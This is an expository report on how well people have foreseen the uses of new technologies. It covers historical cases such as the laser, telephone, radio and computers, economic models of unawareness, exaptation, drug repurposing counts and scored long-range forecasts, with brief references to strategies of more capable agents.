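# How far people can foresee the uses of advanced technologies, and what more capable agents might find in them

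## What does it mean to foresee a technology's uses?

People who invent or study a technology often try to predict what others will do with it. Governments and companies pay for such forecasts, inventors list applications in their patents, and philosophers and economists have asked whether such a list could ever be complete. Agents (people, groups or machines that pursue goals) that know more or can do more than the forecaster may also find uses that the forecaster would not have thought of or believed possible.

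Suppose someone asked a person in the tenth century how people might cool their houses a thousand years later. The person would understand the problem and could suggest sensible solutions, such as building in a cooler place or diverting a stream through the house, but would not think of an air conditioner. In an air conditioner, an electric motor drives a compressor, which squeezes a gas and so heats it. The hot gas gives off heat outdoors and condenses to a liquid. The liquid then passes into a region of low pressure, where it evaporates and takes up heat from the room. Even with a complete blueprint, the person would have no reason to expect the machine to cool a room, because the design relies on facts about pressure, temperature and electricity that they had not been taught.

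Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability*, a page from an online encyclopedia largely about AI, has a version of this example set in the eleventh century, in which people see only a sketch, with no explanation or working machine. This restriction matters because a householder standing in front of a working air conditioner would feel the cold air and could tell what the machine does without any theory.

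### What a forecast can be about

A forecaster in 1880 could have asked four separate questions about the automobile: whether a carriage could move under its own engine, how fast and how far it would go, what people would use it for, and how towns and families would change once most people drove. Answering one correctly gives little assurance of answering the next correctly. In *Predicting traffic jams, drive-in theaters, and the sexual revolution*, O'Toole (2025) traced how science fiction writers came to make this point. Isaac Asimov wrote in 1953 that predicting the automobile in 1880 was easy and predicting a traffic problem was very hard. In 1972 the editor Gardner Dozois wrote that most science fiction could predict the car, and some could predict the drive-in cinema, but almost none could predict how the drive-in would change teenagers' sexual behaviour. He saw the same progression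 in atomic energy, from the bomb to the atomic submarine and then to the government bodies that grew up around the technology.

Here, a use is a purpose that someone makes a technology serve. Foreseeing a technology's uses is different from forecasting its performance. A person could predict a laser's power and wavelength exactly and still not foresee that it would carry telephone calls. Uses also differ from most social effects, such as traffic jams, which drivers cause without meaning to. Some effects are also uses, however. Courting in parked cars was a social change, but it was also something teenagers used cars for.

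Professional forecasters have mostly tried to predict whether a technology will arrive, when it will arrive and how well it will work. In the US National Research Council's *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010), an expert committee defined technology forecasting as predicting the invention, timing, characteristics, performance or spread of a machine, material or process "serving some useful purpose", and took that purpose as given. Later in the chapter, the committee described a method for projecting how technologies evolve, based on people's tendency to find more applications as prices fall and benefits improve. This happened when satellite positioning moved from the military into everyday electronics. A forecaster who relies on that tendency can expect new uses without being able to name one.

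The rest of this report is mainly about what people will use a technology for. It discusses the other three matters where they affect what uses people foresee, as they often do, because someone who wrongly believes that a device cannot work will overlook its uses.

### Three grades of failure

The mildest failure of foresight is to overlook a use that everyone accepts once they see it. Someone may own a phone for years, photograph only people and places, and never think of holding it behind the refrigerator to read the serial number. Once they see a friend do this, they need no persuading, because they already knew all the facts and had just not put them together.

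A more serious failure is to disbelieve a use until someone explains the missing facts. Heat pumps are an everyday example. They run on the same cycle as an air conditioner but move heat in the opposite direction. Carbon Brief's *Factcheck* describes air-source pumps as drawing energy from the outside air. A refrigerant colder than that air takes up heat from it, and the compressor then raises the refrigerant's temperature until it can warm a room. This sounds impossible to anyone who thinks winter air contains no heat. *Knowledge gap preventing homeowners from buying heat pumps*, from the British Columbia electricity utility BC Hydro, reports that 18% of respondents to the utility's 2022 survey held the misconception that heat pumps do not work in cold weather. These people rejected a use that already existed, though some may have been relying on outdated information rather than misunderstanding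 the physics, since BC Hydro concedes that earlier models did not suit everyone.

Expertise doesn't prevent people from wrongly dismissing a future technology, and it can make them more confident in dismissing it. In *Profiles of the Future*, the science fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke (1962) imagined telling a scientist of about 1890 that two pieces of uranium 235, brought together suddenly, would release as much energy as ten thousand tons of coal. The scientist could have explained that this was impossible because energy has to come from a definite source, such as a chemical reaction or a compressed gas, and the figure was more than a million times what the most powerful chemical reaction could give. Each step of this argument was reasonable given the physics of the day, but the scientist didn't know about nuclear fission.

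The most serious failure would be a use that a person could not understand even after being taught, and people disagree about whether adult humans face any such uses. The usual comparison is a chimpanzee looking at an air conditioner, which no amount of teaching would help it understand. Clarke came close to saying the same of people when he held that the components of a television set or a nuclear reactor would be incomprehensible to anyone born before the twentieth century, whatever their education or intelligence. Taken literally, this is wrong, because people born in the nineteenth century, including Ernest Rutherford and Niels Bohr, worked out much of the physics. Archimedes would have needed a long education first, so his case belongs with the disbelieved uses. The dispute is partly about what should count as understanding. A person with enough paper and patience could follow every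 step of a very long calculation and still not know why its result was useful.

Sorting real inventions into these grades is a matter of judgement. Clarke divided inventions into the expected and the unexpected. The writer Kevin Kelly, in The Technium's *Expected and Unexpected Inventions*, described the method as a "perplex the ancient" test of whether Leonardo da Vinci or Benjamin Franklin would grasp an invention's basic function and workings on seeing it. Kelly knew of no data behind Clarke's list and called his own additions subjective. He also noticed that people can understand what something would do without knowing how it would work. Leonardo would grasp the idea of teleportation at once, although nobody alive can explain how to do it. To foresee a use, a person has to connect function and workings, and believe that a given device would serve a given purpose.

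Arbital's writers have terms for the overlooked and the disbelieved as they arise between two agents. Cognitive uncontainability is the condition in which one agent cannot hold all of another's possible strategies in mind, so that the other may do something the first never considered. Under strong uncontainability the first agent would not expect the strategy to work even on being shown it, unless someone also taught it further facts. Both conditions hold only relative to a domain. The best possible player of tic-tac-toe can do no more than draw against a person who knows the basic strategy, because that person can hold the whole game in mind. Arbital's *Advanced agent properties* contrasts this with rich domains, in which further search goes on turning up better solutions, and which are more likely to have rules that people have not yet discovered. (Whether strong uncontainability holds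 between people and future machines is a separate argument.)

### Finding a use and checking one

Many uses of a technology are hard to find because people must search a very large number of combinations of devices, materials and purposes. Checking a proposed use, though, takes only a moment's thought. In the same way, a thief may need hours to open a combination lock by trial but only seconds to test a number he is given. An overlooked use is one that people could easily have checked but failed to find.

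When people don't believe a device has a certain use, inspecting it doesn't let them check the claim either, but teaching them the facts or running the device can convince them. Someone who learns the facts can reason from the design to the result. This requires no working machine, but the learner must have grounds for accepting the facts, and in the uranium case these contradicted everything a good physicist of 1890 would have relied on. A demonstration can convince people who learn no theory, as most owners of air conditioners never do, but someone has to build the device first, and its effect has to appear soon. An air conditioner produces cold air within minutes, while a paint that protects a bridge for fifty years would take decades to demonstrate fully.

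The difference between finding a use and checking it is relevant to more capable agents. A person who receives a proposal from someone better informed does not need to be able to invent it. If there is an easy and reliable way to check the proposal, the gap in ability between them matters much less.

The National Research Council committee observed that nobody can know beforehand whether a forecast is accurate unless it states something already known, and it preferred to judge forecasts by whether they led to better decisions. In a list of uses, omissions are also harder to find than errors, because somebody will eventually try a listed use and find out if it is wrong, but the list's author has nothing to try when a use is missing.

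### Uncertainty and unawareness

Economists distinguish unawareness from the more familiar conditions of risk and ambiguity, as Schipper (2014) explains in *Unawareness*, a survey of the formal literature. Under risk, a decision maker can list all the relevant possibilities and give each a probability. Under ambiguity, the list is still complete, but the person has trouble assigning probabilities. Under unawareness, the person has no conception of some of the possibilities, so the list is missing entries.

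One of Schipper's examples concerns a new use for a firm's product. The firm is worth $100 a share. Its owner knows that a possible lawsuit would cut that value by $20, but has never thought of the new use. A potential buyer has thought of the new use, which would add $20, but has never thought of the lawsuit. Neither knows whether the event they have in mind will happen, so the owner thinks a share is worth either $80 or $100, and the buyer thinks it is worth either $100 or $120. To the owner, an offer of $100 a share looks like the most the firm could be worth. Estimating the probabilities more carefully would not help, because the owner has never considered the new use, even as something unlikely.

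The standard mathematical model of knowledge cannot represent this situation, as Eddie Dekel and colleagues showed in 1998. The model begins with a set S of all possible states of the world. An event E, such as "this mould has antibiotic properties", is the set of states in which it is true. Write K(E) for the states in which a person knows E, U(E) for those in which the person is unaware of E, and ¬ for "not". Four conditions seem reasonable:

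- Someone unaware of E does not know E, and does not know that they do not know it.
- Nobody ever knows that they are unaware of E in particular.
- Someone unaware of E is also unaware of being unaware of it.
- Everyone always knows S, that is, knows that one of the listed states is the true one.

Together they give

U(E) ⊆ U(U(E)) ⊆ ¬K(¬K(U(E))) = ¬K(S) = ∅.

Suppose a person is unaware of E. By the third condition, they are also unaware that they are unaware of E. By the first, they therefore do not know that they do not know this. But by the second, "they do not know that they are unaware of E" is true in every state, so it is the same event as S, and by the fourth, everyone knows S. This is a contradiction, so there is no state in which anyone is unaware of anything. Later models avoid this result by giving up the single list of states. Aviad Heifetz and colleagues (2006) used several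 sets of states, some richer than others, in which each person reasons using the set that contains only the matters they can conceive of. The owner then reasons about states that include lawsuits but not the new use.

People can still suspect that their list is incomplete. *A representation result for choice under conscious unawareness* calls the belief that one may be unaware of something "conscious unawareness". This belief is compatible with the second condition above, since a person may be sure that a material will have uses they have not thought of without being able to name any. Kochov (2018), in *A behavioral definition of unforeseen contingencies*, modeled someone in this position and found a way to distinguish unforeseen events from events of ambiguous likelihood using choices made over time.

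Unawareness and disbelief call for different remedies. Someone who is unaware of a use, like the owner in Schipper's example, only needs to be told about it. The respondents who doubted heat pumps had already been told about them and needed facts or a demonstration.

### What "more capable" covers

One agent is more capable than another in a given domain if it reaches more goals there. It may know more facts, search faster or over a wider range of options, reason better from the same facts, or have better means of acting, such as finer tools, more money or a laboratory. A group may also pool abilities that no member has alone. For example, a nurse knows that dressings stick to wounds, a chemist knows of a film that sticks to nothing, and when they talk they discover that the film could be used in dressings.

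*Superintelligence 5*, a reading guide to a book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, makes a similar distinction between three forms of superior intellect: one that does what a human does but faster, one composed of many smaller intellects, and one that can do intellectual work that humans in practice cannot. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) divides mental ability more finely and separates working memory, storing new knowledge, retrieving it accurately, and speed. Neither scheme counts tools among the mental abilities, but tools can determine whether a foreseen technology can be built. Charles Babbage worked out the principles of an automatic computer in the nineteenth century and knew what it would be for. On Clarke's account, he could not finish it because nobody could yet make cogs and gears precisely enough.

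One reason to keep these parts separate is that they address different failures. A wider search can find overlooked uses without any new facts. It helps much less when a use depends on an undiscovered law of nature, because the searcher could come across the right design without recognising it. In that case the agent needs new knowledge, usually from experiment.

People in the twentieth century could cool their houses because they had inherited more knowledge and better tools than people in the tenth, and because far more of them were at work. They belonged to the same species and did not need better brains to do it. The air conditioner therefore shows how much knowledge and equipment can add to the range of uses, but it doesn't directly measure what greater intelligence would add if knowledge stayed the same. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1* makes the related complaint that Bostrom's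 book uses "intelligence" in three quite different senses. An argument that shifts between senses can use evidence about one to support a conclusion about another.

How surprising a program's strategies are is a poor guide to how capable it is. Arbital points out that a program less competent than a person overall can still produce strategies nobody expected, because it searches a part of the space of possible strategies that people find hard to handle.

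## Did inventors know what their inventions would be used for?

Most inventors have known at least one use for what they made, because they were trying to solve a particular problem. They have been much worse at foreseeing other uses. In *Uncertainty and Technological Change* (1996), the economist Nathan Rosenberg collected many of the best-known examples and tried to explain them. He was mainly interested in inventions that already worked but whose eventual uses were still uncertain.

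### Rosenberg's cases

Charles Townes, who won a Nobel Prize for research behind the laser, recalled that the patent department at Bell Labs, the telephone company's research arm, at first refused to patent the laser. The lawyers said light waves had never been important to communications, so the invention had little bearing on the company's business. In 1966 the best transatlantic telephone cable could carry 138 conversations at once. The first transatlantic optical-fibre cable, which used laser light, opened in 1988 and could carry 40,000, and cables of the early 1990s could carry nearly 1.5 million.

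Western Union, the telegraph company, turned down a chance to buy Alexander Graham Bell's 1876 telephone patent for $100,000. Bell had titled the patent as an improvement in telegraphy. Guglielmo Marconi expected people to use radio for private messages between two points that no wire could join, and he thought his customers would be steamship companies, newspapers and navies. When someone proposed public broadcasting, a future leader of the industry could think of only one regular use for it, the Sunday sermon, because that was the only occasion when one person regularly addressed a mass public.

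Before 1950, the prevailing view was that a few computers could probably meet the world's demand, and Thomas Watson Sr., the president of IBM, rejected the idea of a large market. In 1956 the Harvard computer pioneer Howard Aiken said that if a machine for solving differential equations turned out to share its basic logic with a machine for making out department-store bills, it would be "the most amazing coincidence that I have ever encountered". According to Rosenberg, *The New York Times* covered the transistor in a small item in its radio column and suggested only that it might improve hearing aids. British inventors built the steam engine in the eighteenth century to pump water out of mines, and for a long time people thought of it only as a pump.

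### Why the uses were hard to see

New inventions tend to be crude at first, and people judge them by that early form. The early electronic computer ENIAC had 18,000 vacuum tubes and was more than 100 feet long. If each tube had lasted four years on average, one would still have failed about every two hours. Anyone who expected computers to stay like this had good reason to think few customers would want one. The computers that businesses later bought in large numbers were much smaller, cheaper, faster and more reliable. In Rosenberg's view, Watson misjudged the market because he misjudged how much the machines would improve.

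A committee of the US National Academy of Sciences made a similar error in 1940 about gas turbines for aircraft. It concluded that a turbine would have to weigh 15 pounds per horsepower, while existing piston engines weighed just over one pound per horsepower, and called the idea impractical. Within a year the British were running a turbine that weighed 0.4 pounds per horsepower.

Many uses also depend on a second, complementary invention. Fog, rain and buildings block a laser beam in the open air, so lasers were of little use for telephone calls until engineers could send the light through very clear glass fibre. Optical fibre existed in the early 1960s, when the first lasers appeared, and doctors were starting to use it to look inside the body, but it was too crude for telephone lines. To foresee this use, Bell's lawyers would have had to expect much better fibre and think of combining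 it with the laser. Rosenberg noted that an excellent book on the telecommunications industry, published as late as 1981, did not discuss fibre optics.

Bresnahan (2012), in *Generality, Recombination, and Reuse*, put this problem into a simple economic model. He distinguished a firm's technical knowledge of what it can make from its "entrepreneurial knowledge", meaning what it knows about other firms and industries. Suppose an inventor can develop an invention A at a cost r and earn V(A) from it alone. If A works well with another invention, B, the two together create an extra value V(A,B), and A's inventor receives a share s of it. Let k be the probability, in the inventor's judgement, of finding such a B. The expected gain from inventing A is

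V(A) − r + s × k × V(A,B).

Suppose that A costs 100 to develop and earns 80 alone, that the combination is worth 200, and that the inventor would get half of this. If k is 0.1, the inventor expects to lose 10 and will probably not go ahead. Once B is on sale, people can examine it and see how it might fit with A. If k then rises to 0.6, the inventor expects to gain 40 from the same project. In this model an inventor can reason well and still miss the most valuable use of an invention, because the relevant knowledge belongs to another industry or does not exist yet.

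People also tend to treat a new system as a supplement to the old one. In the 1830s and 1840s, they thought of railways as feeders for the canals, to be built where the land did not suit a canal. J. J. Carty, chief engineer of the New York Telephone Company, said in 1915 that the wireless telephone would mainly reach places where nobody could string a wire. Marconi saw radio in much the same way, comparing it with the telegraph, which carried a private message from one person to another. By that standard, radio had the advantage of needing no wire but the serious fault that anyone with a receiver could listen. Broadcasters later built an industry on being able to reach everyone with a receiver.

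Inventors often start with a narrow problem, and the solution then spreads to industries they know little about. After a series of improvements, the steam engine could drive textile factories and iron mills. People then put it into locomotives and ships, and before the Civil War, Americans used it more for transport than for manufacturing. Later in the nineteenth century it drove generators, whose electricity supplied power in small amounts to places where nobody could have used a steam engine directly. To predict these uses, someone draining a coal mine in 1750 would have had to foresee a chain of inventions by people in other trades.

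Aiken had a similar difficulty because he thought of the computer as a tool for scientific problems. Scientists often needed long calculations on a few numbers, while a department store needed simple arithmetic on thousands of records, so it was natural to expect two different machines. But a general-purpose computer does whatever its program specifies, so people could adapt one basic design to both jobs.

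Even when a device works and everything it needs is available, somebody has to notice that people would want it. David Sarnoff, a Russian immigrant with little schooling, imagined radio bringing music and news into every household, and he later led the Radio Corporation of America (RCA) as this happened. Marconi knew far more about the technology but did not imagine this use. Sony's Walkman combined batteries, magnetic tape and earphones, which people already had. Rosenberg thought the real breakthrough was Akio Morita's recognition that people would listen to music while walking or jogging.

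The video recorder is a less clear-cut example. The American pioneers, RCA and Ampex, first thought of it as equipment for television stations, but some American developers also knew that households might buy it. Japanese manufacturers saw the same use, and Rosenberg thought the crucial difference was their confidence, based on experience, that they could make the machine cheap and good enough.

### Failures of nerve and failures of imagination

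In *Profiles of the Future*, Clarke classified failed predictions by the forecaster's error. In a "failure of nerve", the forecaster has all the relevant facts but will not accept the conclusion they support. One of Clarke's examples was A. W. Bickerton, a professor who argued in 1926 that nobody could shoot a projectile to the Moon, because nitroglycerine, the most violent explosive he considered, contained only about a tenth of the energy needed to carry its own weight away from the Earth. His figures were roughly right, but his conclusion was wrong because a rocket burns most of its fuel on the way, so only a small part of its original weight has to escape.

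In a "failure of imagination", the forecaster reasons correctly from the known facts but does not allow for a decisive fact that is still undiscovered. A scientist in 1890 who dismissed the idea of energy in uranium would have failed in this way.

Clarke was mostly interested in whether something could be done, and his two kinds of failure fit Rosenberg's cases only partly. The Academy turbine committee's decision is close to a failure of nerve, since engineers were already working on the machines it rejected. The Bell lawyers' mistake is harder to place. They did not know how another technology would develop, but they did not doubt that a laser was possible, and sending calls by laser required no new law of nature.

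### How well the stories hold up

Some of these stories are less striking in detail. Whatever the lawyers first thought, Bell Labs applied for the laser patent in 1958, and Townes and Arthur Schawlow received it in 1960 under the title "Masers and Maser Communications System". The patent therefore covered communications before anyone had built a working laser.

Bell also understood the telephone better than the title of his patent suggests. The patent claims a method of transmitting "vocal or other sounds telegraphically". In March 1878 he wrote to investors describing wires from houses, shops and factories to a central office that could connect any two of them, and he expected lines between cities as well. Western Union had meanwhile started its own telephone business. It gave up the business in 1879 to settle a patent suit but kept a share of the rental income, so it saw at least some value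 in the telephone.

The transistor is a poor example of missed uses, because its inventors knew an important use from the start. Bell Labs first showed it to the public in June 1948, and the next day *The New York Times* described it working in a radio receiver, a telephone system and a television set. In *Radical Innovations*, a later OpenMind essay, Rosenberg himself wrote that the transistor came from the telephone industry's deliberate search for a replacement for the vacuum tube, because tubes were unreliable and gave off a lot of heat.

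Historians have found no good evidence that Watson made the famous remark about a world market for five computers, which has hurt his reputation. Rosenberg defended the view Watson did hold as reasonable for computers as they were just after the Second World War. Aiken's view is harder to defend, because he was doubting a use that already existed. By 1956 the British catering company J. Lyons had been doing office work on its own computer for about five years.

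A larger problem is how Rosenberg chose his examples. He called his evidence "anecdotal" and said he had deliberately included many of the most important innovations of the twentieth century. Such a sample leaves out inventions whose uses went as planned, proposed uses that experts rightly dismissed, and confident predictions that came to nothing. If experts had dismissed a thousand proposals and been right about 990 of them, the ten they got wrong would still make a long list of foolish predictions.

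Rosenberg also suggested defining a major innovation by its ability to bring about further innovations and investment. Inventions chosen by that standard will have uses that depended on later work, so those uses are unusually hard to foresee. The standard would exclude a better tin opener, whose inventor probably knew how people would use it.

People also make the opposite error, predicting uses that never arrive. In a published reply to Rosenberg, the economic historian Joel Mokyr pointed out that people in the mid-twentieth century had imagined a great deal, including common space travel by the 1990s, but had been mostly wrong. Sellers presumably expect people to want their new products, but Mokyr added that 70% of those that reach supermarket shelves disappear within a year.

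Rosenberg's cases do establish that well-informed people, sometimes including the inventor, can miss a use that later becomes the main one. They cannot tell us how often this happens. (For that one needs forecasts that someone recorded in advance and scored later, including some of Clarke's own.)

### Uses that people foresaw

Sarnoff is Rosenberg's best example of successful foresight. The best-known text of his plan for a "radio music box" dates from 1920, and he said he had first proposed it several years earlier, but the American inventor Lee de Forest had already broadcast opera from New York in 1910. Sarnoff's achievement was seeing that an occasional experiment could become an ordinary household product.

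Clarke's proposal for communication satellites was more original. In October 1945, twelve years before the first satellite, he described in the magazine *Wireless World* an orbit roughly 36,000 kilometres above the equator. A satellite there takes a day to circle the Earth, so it appears to stay still in the sky. Clarke worked out that three relay stations in this orbit could cover almost the whole planet with broadcasts and telephone links. Such satellites began commercial service in 1965.

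Arthur C. Clarke correctly foresaw that satellites would be used to relay communications, although he got some of the engineering wrong, expecting crews to live on the stations. His prediction required no undiscovered physics, because he could calculate the orbit with Newton's laws and engineers already knew how to relay radio signals. But a person can foresee a use correctly without knowing how long it will last. By the 1980s, according to Rosenberg, fibre-optic cables had unexpectedly reduced the prospects of communication satellites.

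Thomas Edison also did better than his critics suggest. He invented the phonograph in 1877 and published a list of ten possible uses the next year. *The Economic Implications of Exaptation* (Dew, Sarasvathy and Venkataraman, 2002) reproduces the list from the historian George Basalla. Taking dictation came first, followed by talking books for the blind, the teaching of public speaking and, in fourth place, music. Edison also listed talking clocks, toys, language lessons and the recording of telephone calls, all of which people later bought in some form.

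He then spent ten years trying to sell the phonograph as an office dictating machine, while other entrepreneurs put it in public places and charged customers a coin to hear a song. Dew and colleagues emphasise that this early jukebox was not on Edison's list. But playing music was, so he had foreseen the phonograph's most important use. His mistake was mainly to rank it below dictation and to resist uses he thought trivial.

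### Exaptation

Dew and colleagues treat the jukebox as an example of exaptation, a term the biologists Stephen Jay Gould and Elisabeth Vrba introduced in 1982. An exaptation is a feature that arose for one function, or for none, and later took on another. An adaptation, by contrast, developed for the function it now serves. In technology, engineers adapt a sword when they change the metal so that it bends less in battle. Raytheon, a military contractor, exapted the magnetron, a component of radar, when it developed the microwave oven after one of its engineers noticed in 1945 that a magnetron had melted a candy bar in his pocket.

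It is not always obvious when an exaptation, in which an existing thing takes on a new function, has taken place. *Measuring exaptation and its impact on innovation, search and problem-solving* (Andriani, Ali and Mastrogiorgio, 2017) discusses the cake pan that became the frisbee. A designer who only imagines throwing a cake pan has not given it a new function, and children who throw one are a doubtful case, since they might have thrown anything. Once people buy cake pans as flying discs, the pan has a new function, even if its shape is the same. On this definition, an exaptation requires a change in what users choose, regardless of what anyone intended. An inventor may therefore have privately foreseen an exaptive use.

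### Counting new uses of drugs

Researchers can avoid some of the selection problem by studying medicines, because they can start with every drug approved in a given period and track how each was later used. A regulator such as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves each drug for stated conditions, so its initial use is on record. American doctors may then prescribe it for other conditions. About a fifth of US prescriptions are for such "off-label" uses, although companies are not allowed to advertise them.

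People have long found new uses for existing drugs. Doctors had given people aspirin for nearly a century before researchers established that it reduces heart attacks by thinning the blood. Rosenberg also mentions beta-blockers, which drug companies introduced for irregular heart rhythm and angina, and which doctors now use for more than 20 conditions.

Researchers followed the 29 new drugs that the FDA approved in 1998 to find out who discovers new uses. They found 143 new applications in the medical literature of the next five years. They searched publications and patents for the first report of each, and surveyed the people who had written those reports. Practising clinicians, working independently of research at drug companies and universities, had discovered 82 of the applications, or 57%. Doctors see many patients with more than one illness, so they can notice effects that the manufacturer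 was not looking for.

Manufacturers may have thought of some of these 57% of uses but decided that too few patients would pay for them. *Drug Repurposing for Rare Diseases* offers some support for this explanation. It reports that 13 of the 68 medicines for rare diseases that Europe licensed between 2016 and 2020 were repurposed drugs, which had gone through 16 separate developments. Academics started 12 of the 16, and ten of those were for a new disease. Companies started the other four, and three of those only modified how an existing treatment was applied.

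Andriani and colleagues asked how far new uses of drugs lie from the original ones. They took 83 drugs that the FDA had approved between 1998 and 2000 and used a commercial database to list the uses that had appeared by 2013, leaving out any that the database classed as ineffective. They then placed each use in a standard classification of diseases, which has 17 broad classes divided into smaller ones, and counted a new use as a long jump if it fell in a different broad class from the original. Because the classification can mislead (pain caused by cancer may appear under cancer, for example), two people also compared each new use with the original and judged whether it was really different. A new use did not count as an exaptation if a paper had linked the drug to the disease before the drug reached the market, which removed 26 cases.

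The 83 drugs began with 151 uses and gained another 430, an average of 5.2 each. The researchers judged 179 of the new uses, about 42%, to be exaptations. Most of the rest were for conditions close to the original one, and people had generally found them by deliberate search. The exaptations were spread unevenly, with none for 46 of the drugs and 45 for a single drug. Only 4.6% of the new uses were radical, meaning a new or greatly improved treatment for a disease that doctors could previously treat badly or not at all. About 95% of the radical uses were exaptations.

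That last figure rests on about 20 uses, and seven of them are uses of thalidomide. A German company introduced the drug as a sedative in the 1950s, and it was withdrawn from sale in 1962 because it caused severe birth defects. In 1964 a doctor named Jacob Sheskin gave it to a patient with a very painful complication of leprosy to help him sleep, and the complication cleared up. Researchers later found that it also worked against multiple myeloma, a cancer of the blood, and several conditions associated with AIDS. Thalidomide is in the sample because the FDA first approved it in 1998, but by then people had been studying its effects for over forty years. Without it, the link between distant uses and radical ones would rest on about a dozen cases.

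More recent counts also show that new uses for drugs are common, but fewer of those uses are far from the original one. Kateel, Hegde and Holla (2025), in *Mapping the therapeutic versatility of WHO essential medicines*, looked up 486 drugs from the World Health Organization's list of essential medicines and found off-label uses for 292 of them, or 60%. The cancer drug rituximab had the most, with 31. Off-label uses in a different field of medicine from the approved use were relatively rare.

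The categories probably explain part of the difference from the 42% figure. Kateel and colleagues sorted uses into 24 broad fields, so a drug that moved from one cancer to a very different one stayed within oncology. They also left out new uses that the FDA had since approved, because those are no longer off-label. Any count of this kind may include uses that turn out not to work. In theirs, strong evidence, such as well-conducted trials, supported only 11% of the off-label uses.

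Counts based on regulatory approvals have a higher standard of evidence but miss uses that nobody paid to test. *Models attempting to quantify the relationship between drug development and financial return* (Crippen and Axelsen, 2025) cites an industry report in which 51% of drugs approved between 2000 and 2023 later had their approved uses expanded at least once. This includes approvals for children or for an earlier stage of the same disease, which are hardly new purposes. *Real-World Evidence in FDA Approvals for Labeling Expansion* gives a narrower count of 142 FDA approvals between January 2022 and May 2024 that added a new indication to an existing drug, and another 76 that extended a drug to new groups of patients. *How many drugs are repositioned each year in Europe?* (Liddicoat, Hamidzadeh and Aboy, 2024) found that European regulators authorised almost as many old drugs for new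 uses each year as they did new compounds.

It is harder to establish how many of these uses came as a surprise. The first antidepressant was a tuberculosis drug, Marsilid, which made patients unexpectedly cheerful. Sildenafil (Viagra) began as a treatment for high blood pressure, and trial participants reported erections. *Computational Drug Repositioning in Cardiorenal Disease* attributes most successful new uses of existing drugs so far to chance findings or observations. However, a historical analysis of antidepressants, *Did Serendipity Contribute to the Discovery of New Antidepressant Drugs?*, finds that discoveries by pure chance are relatively rare. More often, somebody noticed an unexpected effect, frequently in laboratory animals, and researchers then tested it deliberately in patients. The two accounts are compatible if the first clue came by chance and planned research followed.

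Regulators are now looking for such clues more systematically. In May 2026, the FDA was considering a new framework for repurposing approved medicines (Barrie, 2026, *FDA weighs drug repurposing pathway for underserved diseases*). It asked the public to suggest candidates and said it would consider early leads from artificial intelligence as well as reports from doctors.

Some evidence also suggests that researchers can predict new uses from the pattern of existing ones. Polanco and Newman (2025), in *Drug-disease networks and drug repurposing*, built a network that links drugs to the diseases they treat. They hid some of the known links and tested whether various methods could recover them from the rest. The best methods had an average precision almost a thousand times better than chance, but chance is a very low standard here because only a small fraction of the millions of possible pairs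 are useful. The hidden links were also uses that somebody had already discovered, so the test doesn't show how well the methods would predict a use like Marsilid's, which depended on an effect that nobody then knew a drug could have.

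## How accurate are long-range technology forecasts?

A researcher can avoid the selection problem in Rosenberg's cases by scoring every item on a complete list of old forecasts, including the dull ones. Only a few people have done this for forecasts that looked ten years or more ahead. Most of the items they scored concern whether a technology would exist or how well it would work, so the results apply less directly to forecasts of uses.

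### A hundred innovations for the year 2000

In 1967 Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist turned futurist, and Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, which listed 100 technical innovations they considered very likely by the end of the century. Richard Albright scored the list in *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (2002), using a panel of eight experts.

According to Muehlhauser (2017), who reviewed the exercise for a grant-making foundation, each judge separately rated each forecast from 1 to 5. A 1 or a 2 meant that the innovation had arrived, a 3 that it might still arrive, and a 4 or a 5 that the forecast was wrong or absurd. A forecast counted as accurate if its average rating was 2 or lower. This is quite strict, because a forecast that seven judges rated 2 and an eighth rated 4 would average 2.25 and fail.

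About 45% of the forecasts passed. In computing and communications about 80% did, while none of the other eight fields did better than 50%.

The four best-rated forecasts were inexpensive high-capacity communication, pervasive business use of computers, direct broadcasts from satellites to homes, and multiple applications for lasers. The four worst were two forecasts of human hibernation, one of an inexpensive defence against ballistic missiles, and one of the use of nuclear explosives for jobs such as mining and excavation. Four of these eight are forecasts of uses, and three of those were among the best-rated. The entry on lasers named sensing, measuring, communication, cutting and welding, among others. The entry on communication suggested "light pipes", roughly what people now call optical fibre, 14 years before the telecommunications book that Rosenberg criticised for leaving fibre out.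 Kahn and Wiener had some help, since engineers in Britain had proposed glass fibre for telephone lines the year before their forecast.

The nuclear explosives are a counterexample. They already existed and worked in 1967, so the forecasters were right about their performance but wrong about their use. Eight items from the two ends of a list aren't enough to tell whether uses are harder to predict than performance, but they do show that a careful person could predict some uses correctly 33 years ahead.

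Kahn and Wiener were much too confident in their list of 100 forecasts, fewer than half of which came true. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95% of the estimates on the list, which is ambiguous. Muehlhauser inferred their confidence from a second list of 25 "less likely" possibilities, on which they would accept even-money bets "give or take a factor of five". That means odds between 1:5 and 5:1, or probabilities between about 17% and 83%. If they thought everything on the first list was more likely than that, they gave each forecast a probability above 83%.

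### Whether and when

Albright's judges only had to decide whether something had arrived by 2000. A forecast that names the year something will happen is easier to get wrong. *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye et al., 2013) counted a forecast as successful if it missed the actual date by no more than 30% of the time between the forecast and the year it named. If a forecast made in 1990 named 2010, the event had to happen between 2004 and 2016.

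By this measure, 38 to 39% of forecasts for up to ten years ahead succeeded, but only 14% of those for 11 years or more. The longer forecasts did worse even though the margin grows with the length of the forecast. In the same study, experts were best at predicting whether an event would happen, and quantitative methods, such as fitting a trend, were best at predicting when. Forecasters were as likely to expect an event too late as too early.

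A much smaller study looked 30 years ahead. In 1981, researchers drew up 18 scenarios for mental health care. Forecasters expected nine to happen and nine not to. In 2011, Rick Parente and Janet Anderson-Parente found that 13 of the 18 predictions, or 72%, were right. Someone tossing a coin for each scenario would do at least that well about one time in twenty. This is decent evidence of some foresight, though the scenarios were more about how a health service would develop than about how people would use a device.

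### Military technology

*Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) reports the highest scores. Kott and Perconti, both US Army research managers, collected 81 statements about the year 2020 from five 1990s sources, one of them an adventure novel by an army intelligence officer. Ten senior Army scientists then rated the statements in their own fields from 0 (entirely false) to 1 (entirely true).

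The average rating was 0.76. Using more generous measures, Kott and Perconti also found that about 81% of the statements were at least half right and 89% pointed to a line of research that engineers still considered promising. Their 2025 summary for NATO, *How accurate is forecasting of military technologies?*, gave the accuracy as 76% or better, depending on the definition.

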